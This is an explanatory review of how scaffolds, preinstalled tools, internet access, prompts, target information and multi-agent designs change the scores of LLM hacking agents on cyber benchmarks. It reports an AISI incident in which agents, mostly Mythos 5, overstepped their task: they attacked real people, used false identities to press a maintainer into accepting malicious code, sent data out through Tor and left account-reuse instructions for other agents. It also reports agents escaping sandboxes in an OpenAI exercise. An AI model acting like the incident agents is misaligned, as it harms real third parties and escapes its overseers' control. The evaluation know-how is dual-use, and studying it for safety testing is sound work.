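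Weaker models gained much less. With 20 attempts at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 19% with the original prompt and 21% with Naptime. To solve a task in Naptime, a model had to request the source code, write a working script, run the program and report the result, and small models rarely completed the whole sequence. Raising the step limit also helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose score over 20 attempts on the uncorrected memory tests rose from 60% to 76% when Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit to 32 steps.

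### A better-equipped machine

Almost every recent hacking agent has a command line, so the tools it can use depend largely on what the evaluator has installed. Many evaluators use Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system for security testing that offers more than 2,000 packages of tools. Ubuntu, a general-purpose version, comes with few of them.

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, published in April 2026, measured the difference on all 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench. It varied several factors in combination, including the operating system, automatically written prompts, and tips for each category of task. This factorial design can show whether the effect of one factor depends on another. The researchers extended D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which several agents share the work, by giving it a Kali machine with more than 100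 preinstalled tools and adding agents that look for suitable tools during a run.

Using Kali instead of Ubuntu raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points, or 19 tasks. The prompts and tips often lowered scores when the machine was already well equipped. The study also compared ten models from seven providers. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks (59%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (52%). Gemini 3 Flash cost the least per solved task, at 5 US cents.

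The operating system's effect was thus larger than the 7-point gap between the two best models. If one evaluator had tested Claude Opus 4.5 on Ubuntu and another Gemini 3 Pro on Kali, the ranking might have been reversed. The researchers add that their scores partly reflect how well each model works with the tools and the software connecting it to them, so another scaffold could also change the order.

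An agent on Ubuntu can install many of the programs that come with Kali if it has internet access, but it must first identify the ones it needs and then use turns to install them. Both requirements probably contribute to Kali's 9.5-point advantage, which should therefore shrink when agents have more turns and grow when they have no internet access.

A program on the machine is useful only if the model can write a correct command for it. Security programs take many options, and a single misspelling can make a command fail. Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) tested this skill on its own in *KaliBench*. They gave models a request in plain English, asked for the matching command and compared the answer with a reference command, without running it. The benchmark has 8,504 pairs of requests and commands covering 1,642 tools, with 5,000 pairs for testing and the rest for training.

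In the test, models received the request alone, the request with the names of 20 possible tools, or the request with those names and the official documentation. With the request alone, no model with publicly available weights wrote more than 42% of the commands exactly right. Models had more trouble with the options and values that follow a tool's name than with choosing the tool.

To build the benchmark, Li and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3-Max, draft the commands from the official documentation. In an early manual check, more than half of the drafts contained invented or misspelled options, such as `--silent` where the program expects `--silence`. After several rounds of checking, the researchers kept 30.7% of the original drafts.

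The 42% does not predict how well agents perform in practice. The benchmark allows one answer, whereas an agent in a loop would see the error message and could look up the right option in the program's manual. Exact matching also rejects a command that would do the job with a different tool. However, a wrong option doesn't always produce an error. A scan may finish normally but cover the wrong ports, and the agent may then conclude that the target has nothing to attack.

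The strongest recent models can make up for some gaps in their equipment by writing their own tools. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that agents running GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal, an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password), in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Astra agents started on a Kali machine but built or repaired tools as they worked, which AISI said had not happened on any of its earlier ranges.

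This ability is slow and expensive to use. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Good preinstalled tools may therefore still save time and money for models that could manage without them.

The environment also made the task easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let an agent make its connections appear to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

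### Access to source code

Source code lets an agent find some flaws by reading instead of by experiment. An agent attacking a website without the code has to infer what the software does from its replies to requests, and it can miss a flaw because it never sends the request that would expose it. If it has the code, it can find a missing check by reading the relevant function, and it also learns about pages that no link leads to. It still has to confirm that the flaw is real, because another part of the program may block the attack.

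Tests with and without source code therefore measure somewhat different skills. Koyalwar's agents had no source code and usually found the right flaw anyway, but the websites they tested were small and built around common weaknesses. With a large program, the agent has too much to read and must decide where to look. Glazunov and Brand describe this as a large part of security research that tests like CyberSecEval 2 leave out, because each test program is short and certain to contain a bug.

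An agent can narrow the search by starting from a flaw that has already been fixed and looking for similar mistakes elsewhere. Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, was built around this idea. In 2024 it found a previously unreported memory error in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. The software developer Willison writes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that language models are well suited to finding such variants. Fuzzing, the established method of running a program on many automatically generated inputs, often misses them.

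By 2026, companies were using agents to search real software on a larger scale. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. These companies can give an agent their own products' source code, which outside attackers often don't have, so an agent's success for a defender may overstate what it could do for an attacker.

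Attackers and defenders can both read the code of open-source software. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on an exercise in which it told agents running its most powerful models to break out of its test environments. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that some of them escaped by combining several bugs in the lightweight virtual machines that isolate a test. OpenAI then contributed security patches to the Linux kernel and to Moby, gVisor and Kata Containers, three open-source projects for isolating programs.

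These cases show that agents can find flaws in important software, but not how much the source code helped. The agents that escaped may have found some of the bugs by experimenting rather than by reading the code. To measure the effect, an evaluator would have to test the same agent on the same programs with and without the code.

### Internet access and the AISI incident

Evaluators have given agents internet access because attackers have it. An agent may need to download a tool, read documentation or look up a recently published vulnerability. Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is sometimes critical because simulated attacks without it no longer resemble real ones. Irregular has a commercial interest in the question because it builds such evaluations, but AISI had also enabled access for realism.

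In July 2026, this practice led agents to attempt harm outside the test. AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. The agents worked in isolated virtual machines with open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the models' full ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

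In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

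The behaviour varied greatly between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts don't give a reliable rate for any model, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. With open internet access, one attempt can affect the next even when each starts on a fresh machine. This is a problem for ordinary scores too, since estimates of success over repeated attempts usually assume that the attempts are independent.

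AISI identified several contributing causes besides the open connection. The task was difficult, and in some runs an error in the prompt made it seem impossible to solve within the intended limits. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

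Internet access made the attack possible, but later experiments suggest that the model mattered at least as much as the setting. In October, Anthropic restarted the task from one point in the transcript and let several models continue. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 began the attack on the open-source project in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

Such incidents can happen even when evaluators intend to block internet access. In four cases that Anthropic investigated, an evaluation partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. An agent that believes it is in an offline simulation has reason to treat every address it can reach as part of the exercise. Irregular likewise traces most of the problems it found to internet access controls, and says that models mainly mistook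 real addresses for simulated ones.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. On 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it had completed the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluations. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. In August, AISI had planned for the new monitoring to be able to block actions outside a test's scope, and for staff to check that each task could be solved by the intended route.

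AISI's August plan called for detailed network controls in the cyber ranges and required staff to justify any internet access they granted. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* describes a stricter policy, under which AISI would run its future evaluations without internet access. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI has also replaced live web access with a stored copy when training its most advanced models, and Anthropic has disabled live access in its internal evaluations.

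An offline test loses more or less realism depending on what the evaluator provides in place of the internet. Preinstalled tools and a store of software packages can replace most downloads, and a saved copy of the web can replace much of the online documentation. A saved copy also makes results easier to compare, because every model can search the same pages, while the live web changes from month to month. Attacks that depend on outside servers or on deceiving real people are common in crime but hard to reproduce offline. A range can include simulated employees, but an agent's success with them may be a poor predictor of its success with real ones.

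Offline scores are also hard to compare with earlier online ones. Cutting the connection may lower a score because the agent can't download a tool it needs. It may also lower a score because the agent can no longer copy published solutions, in which case the old score was too high. If the evaluator also improves the preinstalled tools, the score may not fall at all.

Rerunning an older model under the new conditions would help separate these effects from real progress. Suppose an older model solved 60% of the tasks online and solves 50% offline. A newer model that solves 55% offline is then an improvement, even though its score is lower than the older model's original 60%. This correction is approximate, because a model that can write its own tools probably loses less from being offline than one that has to download them.

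## Instructions, hints and information about the target

An agent with internet access can look up facts about its target. An evaluator can also put such facts in the prompt, next to two other kinds of text that people also call "prompting":

- behavioural instructions, which set a role, a way of working or an output format, such as "plan before you act";
- task advice, meaning tips, worked examples or background documents about a type of problem;
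- target information, meaning facts about the particular system under attack, such as where its flaw is and what kind of flaw it is.

Behavioural instructions and task advice are part of the scaffold, and an attacker could reuse them on any target. Information about the target changes the task, because an agent that is told where the flaw is doesn't have to find it. Two scores are therefore comparable only if the agents had the same information about the target.

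General advice can reveal information about the target, depending on when it is given. An evaluator who supplies a general document about database attacks only for websites with a database flaw reveals what kind of flaw to look for.

### Security prompts for a plain coding agent

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues reported that two security prompts did not improve a plain coding agent. They ran Codex with GPT-5 on all 104 tasks of the XBOW benchmark, twice with each of three prompts. The first was Codex's default. The second put detailed security instructions in the task prompt. The third gave security instructions at the level of the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before any task. The model, its reasoning effort and the limit of 75 cents per task stayed the same.

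| Prompt | Solved, first pass | Solved, second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| Detailed security prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

The extra money all went on failed attempts, which were more common and more expensive. A failure cost 51 cents on average with the default prompt, 55 with the detailed prompt and 59 with the system prompt, while a success cost 13 to 15 cents with all three. The system prompt also led agents to make 31% more tool calls. Since failures came closer to the 75-cent limit, the limit probably stopped more of them. The security prompts might therefore do relatively better with a larger budget.

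Dhakal and colleagues acknowledge that two passes are few. With the default prompt, both passes solved 70 tasks, but only 59 of these were the same. Another 22 tasks succeeded in one pass and failed in the other. Such reversals give a rough estimate of how far chance alone could move the averages. If $D_1$ tasks change their result between two passes with one prompt, and $D_2$ with another, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is about

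$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{D_1 + D_2}{4}}$$

The table implies that 14 tasks changed their result with the detailed prompt and 22 with the system prompt, so the standard error is about 3 tasks in both comparisons with the default. The detailed prompt averaged 9 tasks fewer than the default, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The system prompt averaged 6 fewer, which is less clear. The standard error is uncertain because it rests on one pair of passes per prompt. On these tasks, the detailed prompt probably lowered performance somewhat, while the system prompt may have made no difference.

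The result covers only two prompts, one agent and one model, but it is consistent with NYU CTF Bench, where tips and automatically written prompts often hurt performance. *CyberEvolver* tests task advice more broadly, using a method called ACE that collects lessons from many tasks in a shared "playbook" for the agent to read. It compares ACE with a minimal agent, using four models on four sets of tasks. With four attempts at each task, ACE did better in 6 of the 16 comparisons, worse in 9 and the same in one.

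One of those sets was AutoPenBench, a collection of 33 penetration-testing scenarios. With the playbook, the score of the weakest model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 22.9% to 36.4%, but that of the strongest, Kimi-K2.5, fell from 60.3% to 45.5%. This suggests that stronger models gain less from advice, though the pattern does not hold everywhere. On NYU CTF Bench, the playbook helped DeepSeek-V3.1 and hurt Qwen3-235B, although the two models started from almost the same score.

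### Earlier results in which prompts helped

Prompts made a much larger difference to GPT-4 in early 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave it a browser, a command line and a Python interpreter, and tested it on 15 vulnerable websites they had set up. They also gave it six documents about web hacking and detailed instructions to be creative, follow promising strategies through and try others when those failed. The agent broke into 11 of the 15 websites (73%) within five attempts. Without the documents and detailed instructions, it broke into two (13%).

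Removing the documents hurt performance more than removing the instructions. The later version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of attacks on Linux machines, reviews this work and reports that removing either one roughly halved the success rate.

Some of the benefit may have come from the overlap between the documents and the test. Five of the six documents covered three types of flaw, and 8 of the 15 websites had a flaw of one of those types. Fang and colleagues checked that the documents contained no specific instructions for their websites. But an agent that has read about a few kinds of attack is likely to try those first, so the documents might help less on websites with other flaws.

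The output format alone also had a large effect in the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024). Researchers wrote 15 new hacking tasks and tested 14 models in 80 configurations. Depending on the configuration, the model had to mark its commands in XML, JSON or Markdown, three common ways of structuring text, so that the scaffold could find them. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher with XML than with JSON. Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 2 72B were much less sensitive to the format, and the researchers found no straightforward reason for the difference between models.

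The researchers chose the format as a simple proxy for prompt sensitivity in general, so the 24.7 points do not measure the value of tips or roles. They are more like the drop in Palisade's agent's performance without structured output. Current coding agents mostly use command formats that developers have trained their models to produce, which probably makes this kind of failure rarer.

Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they changed what the model had to write before each command. In their standard format, the model has to write a reflection, a plan, a thought and a log of past actions. With three attempts at each of the 40 tasks in Cybench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven with this format and six when it wrote only the command. GPT-4o solved seven with the standard format and five with only the command.

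Model settings can matter too, even when the prompt stays the same. In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) ran the D-CIPHER scaffold on 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench with different values for temperature, top-p and maximum output length. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its next token, and top-p limits the choice to the likelier tokens. GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with the default settings and 10 when the maximum output length was doubled.

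However, tuning barely improved on the defaults. GPT-4.1's best result was 21 tasks, and no change raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score above the 38 tasks it solved with the default settings. Shao and colleagues conclude that high temperature and top-p help strong models such as Claude. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the highest score in all three comparisons comes from the same default configuration, so one lucky result could explain all three peaks.

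Noise cannot explain the difference between the large benefit that Fang and colleagues measured and the results from Codex. Chance might hide a gain of about one task from the security system prompt, but it is unlikely to hide a benefit that multiplies the success rate. Two other explanations are more plausible.

One possible explanation is that default prompts have improved. Fang and colleagues measured the effect of removing most of GPT-4's guidance, whereas Dhakal and colleagues added guidance to Codex, a finished product from the company that makes GPT-5. Codex's default prompt presumably already covers much of what a general instruction could add, so extra text may repeat or contradict it.

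The other explanation is that newer models need less instruction. Fang and colleagues wrote their instructions because agents gave up on good strategies or got stuck on bad ones, and developers have since trained models specifically to work through long tasks. But the gains from ReAct in Benkraouda and colleagues' tests suggest that newer models can still benefit from some instructions.

None of these studies separates the two explanations. An evaluator could do so by running an older and a newer model in the same scaffold, with and without the scaffold's default prompt, and adding the same security instructions each time. Until someone does, an evaluator who wants a model's best score should test the default prompt as well as any specialised one.

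The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model refuses a task, so an evaluator can mistake a refusal for inability. In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, safety filters lowered the scores of OpenAI's o1 models and obscured their abilities. An evaluator can also mistake failure for refusal, because many of the apologies in that study's logs looked like refusals but came from models that were failing at the task. The main experiments in *ExploitGym*, a newer benchmark, ran with safeguards disabled under developers' trusted-access programmes so that refusals would not distort the results.

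### GPT-4 with and without a description of the flaw

The best-known figures on how much information about the target helps come from an April 2024 paper, and they are for GPT-4, which is now obsolete. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in real software, including websites, Python packages and a program for managing containers. Their agent, written in 91 lines of code, used a ReAct loop and could search the web. Given the published description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) in at least one of five attempts, with a success rate of 40% per attempt. Nine other models exploited none.

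Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws (7%), although it identified the right flaw in five cases. At its success rate with descriptions, it would have exploited about four of those five. The descriptions therefore seem to have helped the agent exploit flaws as well as find them.

The agent also did not make up for the missing information by searching longer. It took an average of 21.3 actions without a description and 24.3 with one. Fang and colleagues suspected that the model's limited context size was partly responsible, and suggested that planning and additional agents could help.

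*No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024) offered another explanation for why the descriptions helped. Rohlf found public exploits, most only a few lines long, for 11 of the flaws, and the official vulnerability database linked to each exploit. An agent with a description and a search engine could have found a ready-made exploit and run it, while an agent without a description would not have known what to search for. This would also explain why GPT-4 exploited so few of the flaws it identified unaided.

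Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one of the flaws, the one in the container program. GPT-4 failed because the description left out a technical detail that the public exploits include. This informal test covered only one flaw and cannot show what the original agent did. Fang and colleagues withheld their prompt on ethical grounds and, according to Rohlf, did not release their code or the model's outputs either, so outsiders could not check whether the agent had copied exploits. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told the technology news site The Stack that the paper "shows no real evidence".

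Rohlf also objected to the sample. Researchers and companies report thousands of flaws every year, and Fang and colleagues could use only those they managed to reproduce. But a sample of 15 is large enough to show that the descriptions made a difference. The 95% confidence intervals, about 62% to 96% for 13 successes out of 15 and about 1% to 30% for one success, do not overlap. The small sample makes it harder to say how large the difference is, and it is risky to apply the 87% to other software because flaws that are easy to reproduce may also be easy to exploit.

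The 87% is best read as GPT-4's success rate with a description and whatever it could find online. That result still matters for security because real attackers can search online too, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4 could write an exploit from a description alone.

Rohlf also made the broader claim that there was little evidence of language models exploiting complex or novel flaws. That was a better description of the models of 2024 than of those of 2026. In *ExploitGym*, Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 for 120.

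### One-day and zero-day scores in 2026

CVE-Bench allows a more systematic comparison because each of its 40 tasks has a one-day and a zero-day version. One task involves a flaw in Tutor LMS, an add-on for websites that offer online courses. In the one-day version, the agent gets a description that lists the vulnerable versions and explains that a missing permission check in several functions lets outsiders add, change or delete data. The description does not name the page to attack, which Zhu and colleagues had to work out from the published fix when they built their own exploit.

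Even in the zero-day version, the prompt gives the agent an administrator's username and an ordinary user's login details, to make some of the eight kinds of damage possible. A real attacker may have to discover all of this.

For *CyberEvolver*, researchers ran the same minimal agent on both versions, with 16 attempts at each task. They used version 2.1 of the benchmark and four models:

| Model | One attempt, no description | One attempt, description | Sixteen attempts, no description | Sixteen attempts, description |
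|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 27.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 27.5% |

The description added 2 to 8 percentage points when the agent had one attempt, but 12.5 to 17.5 points when it had sixteen. Agents without a description gained little from trying again, probably because they kept missing the same flaws. A description gave agents a specific target, so more attempts meant more chances to get the attack right. Reports of how much a description helps therefore need to include the number of attempts.

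These gains are far smaller than the 80 points GPT-4 gained from descriptions in 2024. The two studies used different flaws, models and tools, so no single factor explains the gap. Exploitation itself was often the obstacle in CVE-Bench, as it was for Koyalwar's agents. Even with a description and sixteen attempts, the best of the four models failed on 25 of the 40 tasks.

How much a description helps also depends on the scaffold. With Kimi-K2.5 and four attempts, the minimal agent scored 19.8% without descriptions and 34.5% with them. T-Agent, a scaffold that uses several agents, scored 35.0% without descriptions and 37.5% with them on the same model, a difference of one task. T-Agent seems to have been better at finding flaws unaided, so descriptions had less to add.

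### Guided subtasks in Cybench

Zhang and colleagues tested more detailed information about the target by breaking each Cybench task into questions that lead to the flag. In the task with the login page and the one-time password check, the agent must first say which file contains the login details. It then names the file with the flaw in the one-time password check, answers two questions about that flaw and submits the flag. The agent gets one attempt at each question and moves on even if its answer is wrong.

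Later questions can reveal the answers to earlier ones. In this task, the third question names the file that is the answer to the second. GPT-4o got the second question wrong but answered the rest correctly and captured the flag. Success with guiding questions therefore does not show that the agent could have found every step itself.

With one attempt per task, guidance made little difference overall. The eight models together captured 31 flags without it and 35 with it, out of a possible 320. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 7.5% to 15%, a gain of three tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without guidance, fell from 17.5% to 15%, a loss of one task. Some of these changes may be noise.

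The guided and unguided agents also had different turn limits. An unguided agent had 15 turns for the whole task, whereas a guided agent had five turns for each question. On a task with five questions, the guided agent had 25 turns in total but could spend only five of them on the final step. This may have offset some of the benefit of the hints.

Guidance looked more useful when Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o three attempts in each of four scaffolds. It raised the score in six of the eight model-scaffold pairs and lowered it in none. GPT-4o gained the most, rising from 10% to 20% in a scaffold with a persistent terminal. In the same scaffold, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 20% to 27.5% and solved a task that had taken the fastest human team 2 hours and 3 minutes. Without guidance, the hardest task that either model solved had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes.

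Answering questions about an attack was easier for the models than carrying it out. OpenAI's o1-preview answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, the most of any model, but captured the flag in only 10% of the guided tasks. The questions in Cybench's hardest task, a cryptography problem, point the agent to the technique it needs, but none of the models could use that technique to solve the task.

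## Several agents and layers that translate plans into commands

In Cybench's guided tasks, people divided the work into steps beforehand. Many scaffolds instead have models divide the work, and give the parts to separate agents, each with its own prompt and context. Others use specialised software to translate the model's plan into commands. Both approaches seem to help with attacks on large networks, but on short tasks, most of the measured benefit of extra agents probably comes from making more attempts.

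### Why designers divide the work

*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2017 theft of data from the credit bureau Equifax to show how long a real intrusion can be. The attackers broke into two web servers through a publicly known flaw. They found plain-text passwords on one of them, used these to get into the database servers, and copied data from 48 databases.

An agent that attempts all this in one conversation has more to read at every turn. If each turn adds $c$ tokens and the scaffold always sends the whole history, then over $n$ turns the model reads

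$$c(1+2+\dots+n) = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and an agent rereads its whole history every turn, it reads about 20 million tokens over 200 turns. Four agents that take 50 turns each would read about 5 million in total, if they needed no extra turns to coordinate. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) recorded a run on a single task in which Claude Code condensed its history three times but still read 18.2 million tokens over 219 turns, and did not solve the task.

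A long history can also mislead the model. If an agent wrongly decides at the fifth turn that a password is useless, it rereads that conclusion at every later turn. A new agent with an empty context doesn't inherit the mistake unless the planner repeats it in the instructions.

Planning and execution also need different information. An agent needs a short overview of the network to choose its next target, but it needs exact options and the full error message to run an exploit. Singer and colleagues found that agents working directly from a command line were especially bad at execution. They compared the logs with reference solutions for each attack and found that their best command-line agent had completed only 1% to 30% of the necessary tasks. The agents they studied also spent effort on irrelevant tasks and used fragile methods to keep control of machines they had taken over.

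### What the parts pass to one another

PentestGPT, which Deng, Liu and colleagues released in 2023, stores its plan as a text tree of tasks. One model session updates the tree and picks the next task, another turns that task into commands, and a third summarizes the output. In the original version, a person runs the commands. The session that updates the tree receives only the summary, so it cannot use any details the summary left out.

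D-CIPHER, the 2025 scaffold that researchers later tested on Kali and Ubuntu, has a planner, several executors and an auto-prompter, which writes guidance on how to approach the challenge. The planner assigns a task, and an executor carries it out in its own context and reports back. The planner reads these reports instead of command output, which keeps its context short. But if an executor mistypes a password and reports that the login doesn't work, the planner has no easy way to spot the error.

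*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARTEMIS, a scaffold built for longer runs. A supervisor keeps notes and a task list, and starts sub-agents that work in parallel. The scaffold writes each sub-agent a system prompt suited to its task. It also splits the run into sessions. Between sessions, it summarises progress and clears the context, then resumes from the summary.

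A triage module checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before ARTEMIS submits it, but the module doesn't catch every error. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK", the standard code for success. The server had actually sent it back to the login page.

Incalmo puts its layer between the planning model and the command line. The model chooses a high-level task, such as scanning a network or infecting a machine, and a specialised task agent carries it out with established security tools. Separate services record the state of the network, work out possible attack routes and manage the machines that the agent controls. The model can look up what it needs in these records instead of keeping every result in its context, but it can choose only tasks that the layer supports.

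In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) looked for the effects of lost information in PentestGPT and two other agents made of several modules. The tests used practice machines, and people helped when an agent got stuck. Sometimes one module's scan results never reached the module that chose the exploit, or an agent repeated work it had already done. General models working in a single conversation usually kept track of context better. Huang and colleagues traced 68% of looping failures to the lack of a clear stopping condition and only 22% to missing shared memory.

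They also tried to measure the benefit of better communication. They reported that structured messages between modules raised the share of subtasks completed by 12 to 16 percentage points, and that shared memory raised it by 4 to 14. But for each of the three agents, the starting score and the gains from five additions sum to exactly 100%, which would almost never happen if the gains had been measured separately. The gains look more like shares of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, so their sizes are not reliable evidence.

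### Incalmo on simulated networks

To test Incalmo, Singer and colleagues built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. An agent succeeds on a network if it obtains at least one critical asset, such as a sensitive database. This measure is lenient because an agent that obtains one critical asset scores the same as an agent that obtains all of them.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. ExpertPromptShell, which gives the model a command line and a prompt written with the help of a security expert, succeeded on 3 with the same model. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees.

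A difference of 34 networks is too large to be explained by chance. However, the comparison measures the combined effect of the task agents, the network records and the management of captured machines. Incalmo's builders also gave the task agents expert knowledge, which a command-line agent has to get from its model. This may be why the choice of model mattered little. Incalmo still succeeded on most of the networks with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model.

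The model still seems to add something that ready-made attacks lack. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an attack tool from the research organisation MITRE that has more than 1,000 prepared actions and uses no language model. It made little progress on the ten test networks.

It is less certain how well these results carry over to other networks. Incalmo's builders also made the benchmark, and its attacks use only known vulnerabilities. When Lin and colleagues ran Incalmo with GPT-5 on a university's live network, it stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which they attribute to its rigid task structure. Lin and colleagues built a rival scaffold, but their test suggests that a layer that works on 50 machines may not work on thousands.

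### ARTEMIS on a live university network

In a study published in December 2025, Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities in the university network, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnetworks. They asked the professionals to work for at least ten hours and gave the agents the same type of machine to work from.

Each vulnerability earned points for severity, from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one, and for technical complexity, meaning how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost points on the exploitation part. Lin and colleagues chose this scheme to reward complex attacks over easy ones, whereas standard penetration testing favours flaws that are easy to exploit.

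| Agent | Model | Valid findings | Running time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several | 9 of 11 | First 10 hours counted | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | First 10 hours counted | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | Under 20 minutes | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | Just under 2 hours | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | Just under 2 hours | 19.4 |

Zhang and colleagues built the agent CyAgent for Cybench. The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS used Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents and five models from three companies as supervisors. It scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. The best professional scored 111.4.

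The three GPT-5 rows are the fairest comparison of scaffolds. ARTEMIS led Codex by 14.6 points, of which 11.6 came from complexity and only 3 from severity, so its lead would have been smaller if the scoring had given complexity less weight. ARTEMIS also ran for about 30 times as long. Codex stopped by itself, which is a weakness in a scaffold, but an operator could have restarted it with its earlier findings. The test doesn't show how much Codex would have found in ten hours.

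Switching from GPT-5 to the mix of models raised ARTEMIS's score by 42 points, almost three times its lead over Codex. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to the strength of the models. In CyAgent, however, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by only 4 points. The mix of supervisors may have helped, or one run may have been lucky. The mixed version cost $944 for its full 16 hours, compared with $291 for the GPT-5 version.

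Claude Code and MAPTA, another multi-agent scaffold, scored zero because they refused the task, even though ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals. Their scores are therefore a poor measure of skill, and including them in the ranking makes ARTEMIS's lead in ability look larger than the test can show.

The logs give a better idea of what the supervisor contributes. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent to investigate it, and it had as many as eight running at once. One of the professionals, by contrast, noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But ARTEMIS tended to submit a finding and move on. On a device for controlling Windows machines remotely, 80% of the professionals found a flaw that gave full control, while ARTEMIS missed it and reported only minor configuration errors. The professionals could operate the device through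 its graphical interface, which ARTEMIS struggled to use.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could therefore carry out the attacks but had not identified where to try them. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, so the scores don't measure the ability to avoid detection.

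On Cybench, the same GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of the tasks and CyAgent solved 45.9%, a difference of about one task. Lin and colleagues had not expected a gain, because ARTEMIS improves organisation over long runs but adds no knowledge of hacking. There is little for a supervisor to organise in a single CTF puzzle.

### Five ways to organise the same agent

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, April 2026) describes a more controlled test of five designs, all given the same prompts and tools. The targets were 20 small vulnerable programs, half of them web services and half compiled programs. Each design ran with three models, both with and without access to the source code, for 120 runs per design and 600 in all. A run succeeded if the agent named the right type of flaw and a separate program confirmed the attack.

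The costs per run below follow from the success rates and the published cost per confirmed flaw.

| Design | What it tests | Success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Every flaw on its list, until one works | 50.8% | 2.9 cents |
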